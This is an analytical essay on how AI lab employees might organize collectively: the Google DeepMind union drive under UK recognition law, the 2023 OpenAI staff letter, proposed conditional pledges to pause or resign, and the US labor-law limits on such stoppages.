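The union drive at Google DeepMind began in February 2025, after Google's parent company dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that more than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. The DeepMind union organizers want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the old pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and the right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds.

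After the members' vote, the CWU and a larger union, Unite, wrote to Google to request recognition and gave it 10 working days to respond. Google refused on May 19 but offered to meet the unions through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. This opened a 20-working-day period for talks, which the two sides could extend (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*).

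The talks failed. On November 12, nearly six months after Google's refusal, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order an employer to recognize a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, quotes a CWU official who said managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise." Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. Also on November 12, the organizers, who expected a ballot in the coming months, emailed all UK staff and urged them to take part. On December 1, Steinhorn wrote only that the vote would come soon, and no date appears to have been made public yet.

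Reports of how many staff the unions would represent range from 1,000 to 1,200. The committee may have to decide who belongs in the bargaining unit. The same CWU branch is already in such a dispute with the Wikimedia Foundation over how to treat managers among its UK staff. According to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), the committee scheduled a hearing for October 29 and expected to decide by November 20. A similar dispute at DeepMind would delay the ballot by at least a few weeks.

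Two organizers, speaking anonymously, told Steinhorn that a leaderless student movement in Serbia had partly inspired them. A campaign without known leaders makes it harder for the employer to single someone out for punishment, as Cemex did with Ornelas. But it also gives hesitant staff no respected colleague to follow.

### What British law requires

Britain made union recognition easier to win on April 6, 2026, about six weeks before Google's refusal. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed two of the three main hurdles, according to the government's notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026).

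| Requirement | Before April 6, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Union members needed to apply | 10% of the unit | 10% of the unit |
| Evidence that most of the unit would probably favor recognition | Required | Not required |
| Votes needed to win a ballot | Majority of votes cast, and at least 40% of the unit | Majority of votes cast |

The 10 percent figure may fall too. A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar* explains that ministers can now set it between 2 and 10 percent, and the law firm Osborne Clarke expects them to consult further before changing it.

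If most of the unit already belong to the union, the Central Arbitration Committee can order recognition without a ballot. It may still hold one if, for example, it has evidence that colleagues pressured people to join, according to the government guide *Ballot on union recognition*. In the year to March 2025, unions won recognition without a ballot in 15 cases, and the committee held 11 ballots, according to its *Annual Report 2024-2025*. DeepMind's organizers expect a ballot, so probably fewer than half of the unit are union members.

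In a unit of 1,200, the unions need 120 members to apply for recognition. The organizers hope that more than half the staff will vote and that most of them will vote yes. If 601 people vote, 301 yes votes are enough, or 25 percent of the unit. Under the old rule, the unions would have needed 480 yes votes whatever the turnout. The change makes recognition easier to win but the result less informative, much as the 2010 change did for US airline unions. Yes votes from a quarter of the staff would oblige Google to bargain, but a worker who will walk out only if 60 percent of colleagues do would learn very little from the result.

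British law also limits how an employer can change the numbers. Once the committee notifies it of an application, the employer has five working days to list the workers in the proposed unit, according to Clarkslegal's *Trade union law changes from April 2026*. According to Thompsons' *Trade Union Recognition*, anyone hired after the committee receives the application neither votes nor counts toward the size of the unit, so an employer can't dilute support by hiring. At a fast-growing lab, a recognized union may therefore soon represent many people who had no say in recognizing it.

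A union that loses the ballot can't apply again for three years, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Trade union recognition* (2014). That is three times the wait after a lost US election, and a very long time in AI. Losing is a real possibility. In November 2026, workers at the video game company Rockstar rejected a recognition deal (Kerr, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*, 2026).

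### What the 98 percent measured

CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) attributes the 98 percent to DeepMind employees who already belonged to the union and says they voted to seek voluntary recognition. Nolan's article confirms that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. Several headlines in May said that DeepMind workers had voted to unionize, and Google replied that "there has been no vote to unionize." Google was right that this was not a vote to unionize, though the members had clearly decided that they wanted a union.

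The unions have not said how many people voted, and without that number we can learn almost nothing about the rest of the staff from the percentage. The table shows three possibilities for a unit of 1,000.

| Union members | Members who vote | Yes votes at 98% | Yes votes as a share of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 49 | 5% |
| 300 | 200 | 196 | 20% |
| 500 | 500 | 490 | 49% |

Even if half the unit had been CWU members and all of them had voted, the yes votes would have fallen just short of a majority of the unit. People who join a union before their employer recognizes it are the most likely to want recognition, so a result near 100 percent is unsurprising. The vote's main use was probably to give the union's negotiators a mandate.

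The two unions have also used a petition that covers all Google employees in the UK, not only those at DeepMind. Google has about 7,000 UK employees, so 700 signatures would be 10 percent of them, compared with 70 percent of a unit of 1,000. Unite promises in its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* that Google will not see who signed. The unions keep the names, use them to see where they have support, and show them only to the arbitration committee or Acas, which check the level of support in confidence. The petition dates from when unions had to show probable majority support, or at least reflects that rule. The two unions applied to the committee in 2025 over Google UK, which still had no recognized union in May 2026.

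### Research strikes and the choice of projects

DeepMind staff have also discussed what they call research strikes. Participants would come to work but avoid anything likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Staff had not carried out this threat when the reports appeared, and a vote for union recognition would not authorize it, because British unions need a separate ballot before they call for a strike or action short of one.

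A research strike is harder to verify than a normal strike, where everyone can see who is missing on the first morning. A researcher who avoids promising experiments looks much like one whose experiments have failed. This protects the striker, but it also means that colleagues can't tell how many others have joined. Someone willing to strike only if 60 others do would have to rely on their word every day that they were still taking part.

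The staff and the company also disagree about what a recognized union could bargain over. The organizers want the right to refuse certain projects. The employees Steinhorn interviewed say DeepMind argues that they may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts or technologies they work on. The company seems to be right about what the law can compel. *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1*, the government's guide to the process, says the committee can grant a right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. The unions' own petition names the same three subjects.

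Google could still agree to discuss projects if refusing did it enough harm. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who took part in the union effort before resigning over DeepMind's military contracts, told Steinhorn that AI products need constant maintenance and that labs can't withstand strikes, though she did not think one was close. The staff's skills are scarce, and DeepMind has avoided layoffs for years. But some current and former Google employees told Nolan that layoffs across the industry and heavy spending on AI had weakened their position since 2018, when thousands signed a petition and Google gave up Project Maven, a military AI contract. Both accounts can be true, because a company may badly want to keep its best researchers and still feel little pressure from its other employees.

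One person's resignation did have some effect. Liguori published a clause in her contract that barred staff from criticizing DeepMind for life, and Steinhorn says the company is now looking to change such clauses. But the clause was embarrassing, and much easier for DeepMind to give up than a defense contract.

### OpenAI's letter of November 2023

AI lab staff have come closest to leaving together at OpenAI, where organizing took about a day. The company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday, November 17, 2023, and its president, Greg Brockman, quit in response. By early Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had announced that the two men would lead a new AI team there. Staff then sent the board a letter. About 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed it by that morning, and more than 700, or over 90 percent, had signed by the evening.

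The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new team at Microsoft. They said they would do so imminently unless the whole board stepped down and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a mostly new board that included one of the previous directors. The staff won most of what they wanted before anyone had to resign over the letter.

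The letter set no threshold, so early signers had no promise that the threat would lapse if only 20 colleagues joined. The count rose so quickly that this mattered only to the first signers, since anyone who signed after the first 500 knew that most of the company had already signed.

Microsoft's offer made the threat far less risky than an ordinary resignation and gave staff far more protection than any strike fund does. The letter said Microsoft had assured the staff that there were jobs for all of them, and Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match their pay. For the worker in the earlier example, a guaranteed job elsewhere that cut the loss from failure to $1,000 would lower the chance of success the worker needs from 80 percent to 25 percent.

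Employees also had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Many had more to lose if Altman stayed away than if they signed. Staff also had little reason to fear their managers, because the letter was signed even by Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday and replaced on Sunday night, and Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. With nearly everyone at the company signing, it may have been riskier not to sign.

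It is unclear whether 700 people would really have moved to Microsoft, since employees later told Business Insider that hardly anyone wanted to work there. The board could not be sure of that at the time, and it had good reason not to test the threat, because a company with 70 staff left would have been nearly worthless. The episode shows that lab staff can coordinate within hours and that a threat to leave can sway a board. It is much weaker evidence about a stoppage that managers would oppose and that would cost the staff money, with no rich company to cover their losses.

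### A letter that asks governments to act

More than 1,200 AI lab employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, well over the number who signed at OpenAI. They asked governments to act but did not pledge to stop work.

This makes the letter much easier to sign than a pledge, because signers don't have to follow through on anything or wonder whether enough colleagues will walk out. Some signers may even prefer government action because they think a stoppage by staff would fail. If one lab's researchers stop work, its rivals can carry on, but a law can bind all the labs in a country at once. It would therefore be a mistake to assume the 1,200 signers are nearly ready to strike.

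The letter may still be useful to anyone who wants to organize a pledge, because it gives people a relatively easy way to find out that others share their concern. Gathering outside their schools did the same for Arizona's teachers before they voted on a walkout. But the Arizona organizers asked for the harder commitment within days, at the same schools, through volunteers the teachers knew, and a list of signatures does not create that network.

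### A pledge to pause if enough others do

*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, the proposal from May 2026, comes much closer to an assurance contract. Each signer would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of each leading AI lab sign the same statement. The proposal doesn't set *K* or *N*. Its author suggests counting seven labs as leading: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

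The plan has two stages:

1. A survey asks lab employees whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what stops them.
2. If enough people seem willing, a secure website collects the pledges. Signers give their real names and prove where they work.

The site would publish a running count of signers for each lab but disguise the labs' names, for example "Org. A: 27, Org B: 98." It would keep the signers' names confidential until every lab reached *N*, then publish them. The public could see from the counts how many researchers were willing to make a sacrifice, and signers could see when they might soon have to act. Signers could withdraw, and would be expected to if they left their lab.

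Requiring *N* signers at every lab addresses the worry that rivals would overtake a lab whose staff had stopped. It also means that a shortfall at one lab blocks the whole pledge. If *N* is 50, the pledge fails when six labs have hundreds of signers each and the seventh has 49. If each of the seven labs had an independent 80 percent chance of reaching *N*, the chance that all of them would is about 21 percent (0.8 to the seventh power). With a 90 percent chance at each lab, it is about 48 percent. The chances are probably linked, because success at one lab would encourage people at another, but staff at the two Chinese labs face obstacles that encouragement won't remove.

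The pledge also counts employees regardless of their jobs, so 50 recruiters and safety researchers could satisfy the condition at a lab without slowing its work. *N* is the same at every lab, though 50 people might be a tenth of the researchers at one and a hundredth at another.

Signers could keep the pledge by taking a vacation, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, by walking out against company policy, or by coming to work and doing only safety research. Having these options makes the pledge easier to keep, particularly for people whose visas depend on their jobs. But it would be hard to tell whether someone on vacation was keeping the pledge or had planned the trip anyway, as with the English doctor who arranged to be away during strikes.

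#### The author's doubts and a reader's objections

The author does not plan to run the project and presents the proposal as a request for feedback. One unsolved problem is how to confirm that a signer works at a lab without alerting the employer. The author thinks there is no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Signers could also lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas, the main US visa for skilled workers, would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Some signers could not afford months without pay. Researchers in China might face consequences from the government as well as from their employers.

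The author argues that even a failed drive would be useful, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and that society can't rely on the industry to regulate itself. This is plausible but a poor selling point. A company could equally cite a low number of signatures as proof that its staff aren't worried, and those who signed would have helped it do so.

One reader raised the more basic objection that progress might depend mostly on computing power and data, so a lab could keep advancing without many of its researchers. The reader also estimated from a benchmark index that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were between two and five months behind the leaders in May 2026. If so, a year-long pause that excluded those companies would do little except change who was ahead. The author replied that the labs still needed their researchers, that the two American companies were already on the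 list, and that researchers might be running out of time to have a large effect. Some DeepMind organizers make the same argument for forming a union now, before companies can claim that AI will replace their staff.

I think the first objection is weaker than it sounds, for now. A lab with plenty of computers still needs people to decide what to run on them, and managers wouldn't try so hard to keep researchers who made no difference. But the objection gets stronger as AI takes over more of that work. The pledge also has no deadline for reaching *N*, so if that took three years, the pledge might take effect too late to matter.

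### An agreement to resign over red lines

Another proposal from 2026 starts from a different complaint, that AI companies have repeatedly attracted researchers with promises about safety and then broken those promises. A researcher who privately decides to quit if a company breaks its promises has little influence, because the company can easily do without one person.

The author therefore suggests that employees sign a shared agreement to resign if their company crosses certain red lines. A third party would collect the signatures in confidence and tell the employer only how many people had signed. The third party might also decide whether the company had crossed a line. Everyone would sign the same text, because an employer would find it much harder to take hundreds of slightly different promises seriously.

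The employer's conduct triggers this agreement, however many colleagues have signed. This is a serious gap because if a company crosses a red line when only six people have signed, those six have promised to resign almost alone, which a conditional pledge is meant to prevent. The proposal mentions encryption that could keep reports sealed until enough people had reported the same thing, but as a way to manage without a trusted third party. It does not specify how many signatures would be enough.

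The author had considered a union first and saw several obstacles in US law, including limits on what unions can bargain over and on who can join. After reading a response from a labor law specialist, the author became more optimistic about a union. The author also has many doubts about the resignation agreement:

- The red lines have to be serious enough that people would give up millions of dollars in stock they have not yet earned, but they also have to come early enough for a mass resignation to help.
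- An employer would look for ways to keep advancing its AI without technically crossing a line.
- Letting a third party judge violations may only move the argument to that third party.
- Nonprofits could sponsor visas for people who resign, but one might suddenly have to hire dozens of them, and each would need real work to do.

Two objections from the discussion below the proposal seem hard to answer. One reader thought that most employees would never sign because of stock they had not yet earned. Another replied that resignation also ends a worker's bargaining power, so the threat works only once. Strikers can return when they reach a deal, and they can strike again if the employer breaks it. At OpenAI the threat to resign succeeded because the board gave in before the staff left. If they had left, they would have had no further say in how OpenAI was run.

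Another reader argued that ordinary union contracts already deal with much of this. They can protect people from dismissal without good cause, cover immigration problems and let stock keep accumulating during a strike, and a strike fund can replace some wages. This is a strong case for a union where staff can get one, but the contract protections exist only after an employer has signed, and Google has so far declined even to recognize the unions. One commenter compared workers who bargain together to companies that fix prices. That is an argument against unions in general, and it doesn't account for these signers' aim, which would be to change what their employer does rather than raise their own pay.

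### How the five compare

The four questions asked of cards, strike votes and strike funds give quite different answers for these five efforts.

| | Threshold | Signer's loss if support falls short | What binds the signer | Who verifies the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind ballot | Majority of votes cast | A three-year wait, but individual votes stay secret | Nothing, since a yes vote is not a promise to act | An independent person appointed by the committee |
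| OpenAI letter | None | Possible conflict with the board, softened by Microsoft's offer | Reputation | The employees themselves |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | None | Little, since nobody has promised to act | Nothing to carry out | Less important, since no job depends on the number |
| Pledge to pause | *N* people at each lab | Little if the names stay secret, but a leak could cost a job | Reputation, once the site publishes the names | The website, by a method not yet worked out |
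| Agreement to resign | None, since the employer's conduct is the trigger | Possibly resigning almost alone | A signed promise, with no stated penalty for breaking it | A third party |

Only the pledge to pause protects a worker from having to act with too few colleagues, and only the DeepMind ballot has a count that both sides have to accept. Volunteers running a pledge website would have to earn trust in their count. An opponent could add fake employees until the pledge appeared to reach *N*, and the real signers would then walk out in much smaller numbers than they expected. Stricter checks against this would require collecting more information about each signer, which would make a leak more harmful. The labor board checks union cards against a staff list from the employer, but lab staff who want to keep their pledge secret can't ask for one.

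None of the five has shown how many lab employees would give up pay to keep a promise to one another. OpenAI's staff never had to leave, the "Pacing the Frontier" signers promised no stoppage, and a DeepMind employee can vote for the union and still work on Gemini the next day. The first group to make a pledge will therefore have to choose its threshold without data from any AI lab on what share of pledgers follow through. Resident doctors could estimate from their early strikes roughly how many colleagues would join later ones, and even a one-day stoppage would give lab staff their first such figure.

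## Legal protection for US staff who stop work without a union

In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a company had to take back seven machinists it had fired for walking out of a cold shop, and pay their lost wages. The machinists had no union. On January 5, 1959, the temperature in Baltimore fell to 11 degrees Fahrenheit, and the furnace that heated the shop had broken down. The foreman remarked that the machinists would go home if they had any guts, and seven of the eight on the shift left without permission or a written demand. The company's president ordered their dismissal that morning.

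Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act together over working conditions, with or without a union. In NLRB v. Washington Aluminum Co. (1962), the Supreme Court held that this right protected seven non-union workers who were fired for walking out of a bitterly cold shop after its furnace broke down. The company argued that the men should first have made a demand that it could meet, but the Court replied that they had no representative and "had to speak for themselves as best they could." The company was already repairing the furnace, but the Court considered this irrelevant because workers don't have to show that a walkout was wise. The Court also rejected the company's defense that the men had broken its rule against leaving without permission, since such a rule would let an employer forbid any strike.

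The Court noted that Section 7 does not cover action that is illegal, violent, in breach of a contract or so disloyal that it is "indefensible". Staff at an AI lab could avoid all of these and still be unprotected, because their complaint may not be about their own working conditions.

### Whether AI safety is a working condition

In 2004, the labor board reached the opposite result in another case about temperature. Employees of a New York nursing home had called a state hotline to report that the building was too hot. The board found that they were concerned about the residents' comfort rather than their own working conditions, so Section 7 did not protect them. A researcher who stops work because a model might harm the public is in much the same position.

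In the closest recent case, two Microsoft employees organized a walkout, vigil and fundraiser at the company's headquarters in 2024 over its cloud contracts with the Israeli government. Security staff repeatedly told them to move the event to public land nearby, and Microsoft fired them after they went ahead. Lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) concluded in *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026) that the firings were lawful.

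The employees made two arguments that their action was connected to their jobs. Their invitation linked to a page that linked to a petition from months earlier, which included a demand about the safety of Palestinian, Arab, Muslim and allied staff. They also said the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, and eventually their pay. The lawyers found both connections too remote. They added that Section 7 does not cover attempts to change a company's product or general direction, even if the change would affect its finances. This last point is the most damaging for AI staff, because a demand to stop training a model is a demand about the product.

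There is a reasonable counterargument. In a 2024 case about a Home Depot employee who wore a "Black Lives Matter" message on an apron, the board said that improving working conditions need only be one objective of a protest, even if others matter more. It treated the message as a "logical outgrowth" of complaints about racial discrimination at that store, according to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026). Law360's *Non-Work Political Advocacy Not Shielded By Labor Law* reports that the board has also protected a worker who testified in Congress for environmental safety laws that affected people handling toxic materials. Those laws stood to benefit the public too, but the workers had their own stake in them.

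Lab staff could therefore make a stronger case with demands about their own jobs, such as a right to decline certain assignments or protection from dismissal for reporting safety problems. A demand that the lab not replace them with AI would also be a traditional labor demand. But adding a token demand about jobs probably wouldn't win them protection. The board's lawyers quoted a 2012 appeals court ruling that employees can't gain protection by "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one." In that case, newspaper staff had mainly wanted control over editorial policy.

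Google fired employees who had held sit-ins in April 2024 over another Israeli cloud contract. In their complaint, the employees called the protest "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work," according to Claims Journal. Employees who make such a claim need to identify how the contract changes their own jobs. Occupying an office adds a separate risk, because the Supreme Court has refused to protect strikers who seize their employer's property.

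No board or court ruling appears to have addressed a stoppage over AI safety. The Microsoft memo is not binding, and a lawyer quoted by McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* said a board under a different administration could disagree with it. For now, though, the law may narrow. A federal appeals court threw out the Home Depot ruling in November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Sides With Home Depot Over NLRB in BLM Dispute* (2025). The judges assumed without deciding that Section 7 covered the apron message, but faulted the board's treatment of the company's reasons for its dress rule. The "one objective" test survived, but the board's general counsel has said she will ask the board to overturn it.

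### A different law for SpaceX, and perhaps xAI

SpaceX fired eight engineers involved in an open letter criticizing its chief executive, Elon Musk. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) issued a complaint against the company in January 2024, then had to establish whether it had authority over SpaceX. In January 2026, the National Mediation Board, which handles airline and railroad labor, concluded that SpaceX was a "common carrier by air" because it offers to carry cargo and people into space for paying customers. That decision, *53 NMB No. 8* (2026), puts the company under the Railway Labor Act. The NLRB dropped the engineers' case the next month, according to Bloomberg's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* (2026).

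That February, Musk also announced that his AI company, xAI, would merge with SpaceX, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The mediation board had considered only the space business. It mentioned a 1963 ruling that the airline law did not cover staff of the airline Pan Am who maintained a nuclear research station, because their work had nothing to do with transport. People who train language models could make the same argument. If they lost, they would have weaker protection for organizing and face much higher barriers to a strike, although they could seek damages in court, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Mediation Board’s Memo Shifts SpaceX’s Labor Landscape* (2026).

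### Research leads and managers

Section 7 protects employees, and since 1947 the law has excluded supervisors from that term. An employer can therefore fire a supervisor for joining a walkout that it would have to tolerate from the people under them. A supervisor is someone who meets three conditions:

1. They can do at least one of 12 things to other employees, including hire, promote, discipline, reward, assign or "responsibly" direct them, or they can effectively recommend it.
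2. They use independent judgment in doing so.
3. They hold this authority in the employer's interest.

The NLRB refined this test in *Oakwood Healthcare, Inc.* (2006), about a Michigan hospital where some nurses ran each shift for an extra $1.50 an hour. The board found that 12 nurses who always had this role were supervisors, largely because they decided which colleague would care for which patients. Under the decision, giving someone significant overall duties counts as assigning work, but telling them to do a single task does not.

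A research lead might decide that one of their four team members will build training data for the next six months and another will run evaluations. That looks like assigning overall duties, and if the lead matches people to projects by weighing their skills, it probably also involves independent judgment. A lead who passes on a director's plan, or asks a colleague to rerun an experiment, is much less likely to be a supervisor.

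Directing other people's work counts as supervision only if the lead is accountable for it, as the law firm Benesch explains. The lead must be able to correct the work and face consequences when others do it badly. Giving expert advice isn't enough. In a 1967 case available on Justia, the board treated most Westinghouse field engineers as professionals even though they guided workmen, but it treated lead engineers with special duties on certain projects differently.

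The employer has to prove that someone is a supervisor, and a job title alone is not enough. But a team lead who is fired may not learn whether they counted as a supervisor until long afterwards. If 60 people walk out and 12 turn out to be supervisors, the employer can fire those 12, who may be the colleagues others were following.

The Supreme Court also excludes managerial employees, who make company policy or have real discretion in carrying it out. In 1980, it put professors at Yeshiva University in this group because they largely controlled courses, grading and admissions standards. Scientists aren't managerial employees just because they choose how to run their own experiments, but someone who helps decide whether a lab will release a model might be, even if they supervise no one.

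### Four ways to stop work

Most US employees work "at will," so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. If a stoppage falls outside Section 7, the employer can usually fire everyone involved. The table therefore covers staff who act over their own working conditions and have no contract that bans strikes.

| Action | Can the employer punish it? | What happens to the job |
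|---|---|---|
| Full walkout | No, but it can hire permanent replacements | The striker remains an employee |
| Refusing some tasks while at work | Yes, including by dismissal | It continues unless the employer ends it |
| Repeated short stoppages | Usually yes, if they form a single plan | It continues unless the employer ends it |
| Mass resignation | There is no longer a job to discipline people in | The employees end it themselves |

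Staff who refuse some tasks while staying at work have less legal protection than staff who walk out. In 1946, a federal appeals court ruled on Montgomery Ward employees in Kansas City who had refused to process orders from Chicago, where other staff were on strike. The court said they could strike, but could not stay at work on full pay and choose which duties to perform. In the United States, this rule would probably leave the research strikes proposed at DeepMind unprotected. It would also apply to staff who kept the 2026 pledge to pause by coming to work and doing only safety research without their employer's agreement.

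The law usually protects a single short walkout, and it may also protect a second one over a new problem. Repeated stoppages for the same goal can lose that protection, because workers keep most of their pay while the employer can't plan around their absence. In 2019, the board ruled on this ground that Walmart could discipline workers who had joined a 2013 strike, one of a series by the same campaign. A US group that copied the English doctors' repeated strikes would therefore run a serious risk of losing protection, even if each strike was lawful on its own.

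Staff who resign avoid the question of discipline but give up the right to return. It is also unclear whether the law protects a joint threat to resign. A former NLRB general counsel argued in a memo that threatening together to take other jobs is concerted activity, and that broad non-compete clauses interfere with it. The board never adopted her theory, and her successor withdrew the memo in 2025, according to Reed Smith's *NLRB Retreats on Non-Competes*. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that board lawyers have since accepted a separation agreement that barred a departing employee from soliciting former colleagues. Someone who signed a similar agreement and then urged colleagues to follow could face a claim for breaking it. State law may limit such clauses, and California refuses to enforce most non-competes.

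The board's September 2026 decision restored what Littler calls a mixed-motive standard, which lets an employer punish misconduct during a protected walkout or other protest if it would have punished the same behavior anyway.

### Replaced but not dismissed

In October 1935, telegraph operators at Mackay Radio's San Francisco office went on strike, and the company replaced them with staff from other cities. The strike soon failed. Five of the replacements wanted to stay, so the company told some strikers that they might not get their jobs back. The Supreme Court ruled in 1938 that the company didn't have to send the replacements away to make room for strikers, but that it had broken the law by choosing which strikers to leave out based on their union activity.

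US law can forbid an employer to fire strikers and still let it fill their jobs permanently. Suppose 60 researchers strike and the lab hires 20 permanent replacements. When the strikers offer to return without conditions, 40 can go back at once. The other 20 have a right to suitable vacancies as these open up, unless they have found equivalent work elsewhere. They are still legally employees, but they could go without a paycheck for months or years.

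The rule changes if the employer's own illegal conduct caused or prolonged the strike. Those strikers can reclaim their jobs even if the employer has to dismiss the replacements, because otherwise an employer could break the law, provoke a strike and use it to get rid of union supporters. Caterpillar's workers had this protection in their second strike in the 1990s. At a lab, it might apply if managers fired someone for lawful organizing and colleagues walked out in protest. The strikers would take a risk, though, because the board would decide only later whether the firing was illegal. If it was legal, the lab could keep the replacements.

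### Danger to workers and danger to the public

Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 contains an exception that sounds promising for people who fear advanced AI. Employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions for work at the place of employment" are not legally on strike. They therefore don't break a contract that bans strikes, and the employer can't replace them permanently.

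In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the Supreme Court held that miners' honest fear was not enough to justify a walkout, and that the union needed "ascertainable, objective evidence" of abnormal danger. Airflow in a Pennsylvania mine had dropped to less than half its normal rate, and foremen had failed to record it. The miners walked out when the company let two of the foremen return to work. By then the airflow was back to normal, and the dispute was over whether miners could be safe under those men.

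Strikers can face years of litigation even when they have evidence of a slow danger to themselves. In 1999, the board decided that Section 502 could protect strikers at a Tennessee plant that handled depleted uranium, where the harm came from exposure over time. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the decision in 2002, more than 20 years after the strike began.

A lab researcher who fears a catastrophe would have a much weaker claim. The researcher would face roughly the same risk as someone outside the lab, and the danger would not come from the researcher's own working conditions. The evidence would also be mostly forecasts and model tests, on which experts disagree, rather than measurements such as airflow readings. Section 502 might cover a narrower hazard, such as a dangerous biological experiment in the lab's own building. For most other complaints about workplace safety, staff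 without a union are better off relying on *Washington Aluminum*, because the machinists in that case did not have to prove that the cold was dangerous.

### Visas, equity and confidential information

A worker who is fired illegally may wait years to get the job back. The labor board recently spent 345 days without enough members to decide cases, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum*. Oswalt notes in *Disorganized Labor (Law)* that most workers who are offered their old job after an illegal firing turn it down. Reinstatement is of little use to a researcher on an H-1B visa, because the 60 days allowed to find another sponsor will run out long before the offer comes.

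Striking is safer than resigning for workers on H-1B visas. Under federal immigration rules, they don't lose their status just for striking, though a strike doesn't extend their permitted stay. The 60-day grace period begins if they resign or if their employer dismisses them, whether or not the dismissal is lawful. An H-1B worker and a colleague who doesn't need a visa may therefore take very different risks by signing the same pledge.

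Unvested equity, which an employee receives only by staying, creates a similar divide. Suppose a researcher is due to receive $2.4 million in stock over the next 24 months, in equal monthly amounts. If the company stops vesting during unpaid absences, a researcher who strikes for one month would receive $100,000 of that stock late or lose it. Resigning would usually mean losing the full $2.4 million. Labor law does not generally require a company to keep vesting stock during a strike, so whether vesting continues depends largely on the stock agreement. Even vested stock may carry conditions. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take vested equity from former staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company.

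Employees can share some information that companies want kept private. In a case summarized by the NLRB (2026), a court upheld a finding that an employer had illegally fired someone for creating and circulating a spreadsheet of salaries. But Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins* reports that board lawyers concluded in March 2026 that an employee lost protection by posting a password-protected link to an internal meeting about sensitive business matters, although the post also concerned working conditions. Lab staff can thus discuss their pay and complaints much more safely than unreleased models or security weaknesses. Whistleblower laws may protect certain reports to the authorities, but a right to report a danger does not include a right to stop work over it.

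### What a recognized union would change

Staff can have legal protection before their employer recognizes a union, since the machinists in Baltimore won their case without one. Recognition would still help considerably, because the employer would then have to bargain over pay, hours and other working conditions. A contract could cover dismissal, visas and vesting, and let an outside arbitrator settle disputes.

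These benefits can take a long time. Contract workers who serve Google won a union election that the board certified in 2023, and Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* reports that the board later ordered Google and the contractor Accenture Flex to bargain. Google could contest the election result in court only after that order. Recognition also doesn't guarantee job security. A union has accused Microsoft of including more than 400 unionized game studio employees in mass layoffs without negotiating, according to Law360's *CWA Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating*.

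A US union couldn't force a lab to negotiate over whether to train or release a model, because federal law generally leaves decisions about a company's products to management. The union could bargain over how those decisions affect jobs and working conditions. Even with a union, the lab's supervisors would lack protection, and the lab could permanently replace staff who struck over pay.

Union recognition could leave staff less free to walk out. Employers usually want a promise not to strike while a contract is in force, and a walkout that breaks this promise generally loses its legal protection. The seven machinists had made no such promise. Lab researchers without a contract could also walk out over their own working conditions at any time, while unionized colleagues might have to wait years for their contract to expire.

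## Designing a conditional pledge for AI lab staff

Suppose an AI lab has 1,000 technical staff, and its research would slow badly if 300 of them stopped work. They have no union, so they have no membership list, no strike fund and nobody with the authority to call a strike. They could still borrow most of their rules from unions. A pledge to stop work together for up to 12 weeks might contain these:

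1. The eligible group is the lab's technical staff, except anyone who can hire, discipline or dismiss colleagues.
2. Each signature carries a date and expires after six months unless the signer renews it.
3. Signers can withdraw until the confirmation vote closes.
4. A neutral person checks each signer against a staff list and reports only totals.
5. Signers hear when the total passes 100 and 300. At 525, the neutral person opens a confirmation vote.
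6. The stoppage begins only if at least 350 signers vote yes within three days.
7. Participants vote every week, and everyone goes back unless two thirds of them want to continue.

Each of these rules has a drawback, and some require things that a group without a union may not be able to get.

### Whose signatures count

A pledge has to say in advance which staff count, because it has no equivalent of the NLRB to settle disputes about that. When a union and an employer disagree about who belongs in a bargaining unit, NLRB agents check the cards separately for each proposed unit. If the board then orders an election in a larger unit than the union wanted, the union normally gets two business days to collect any extra signatures it needs.

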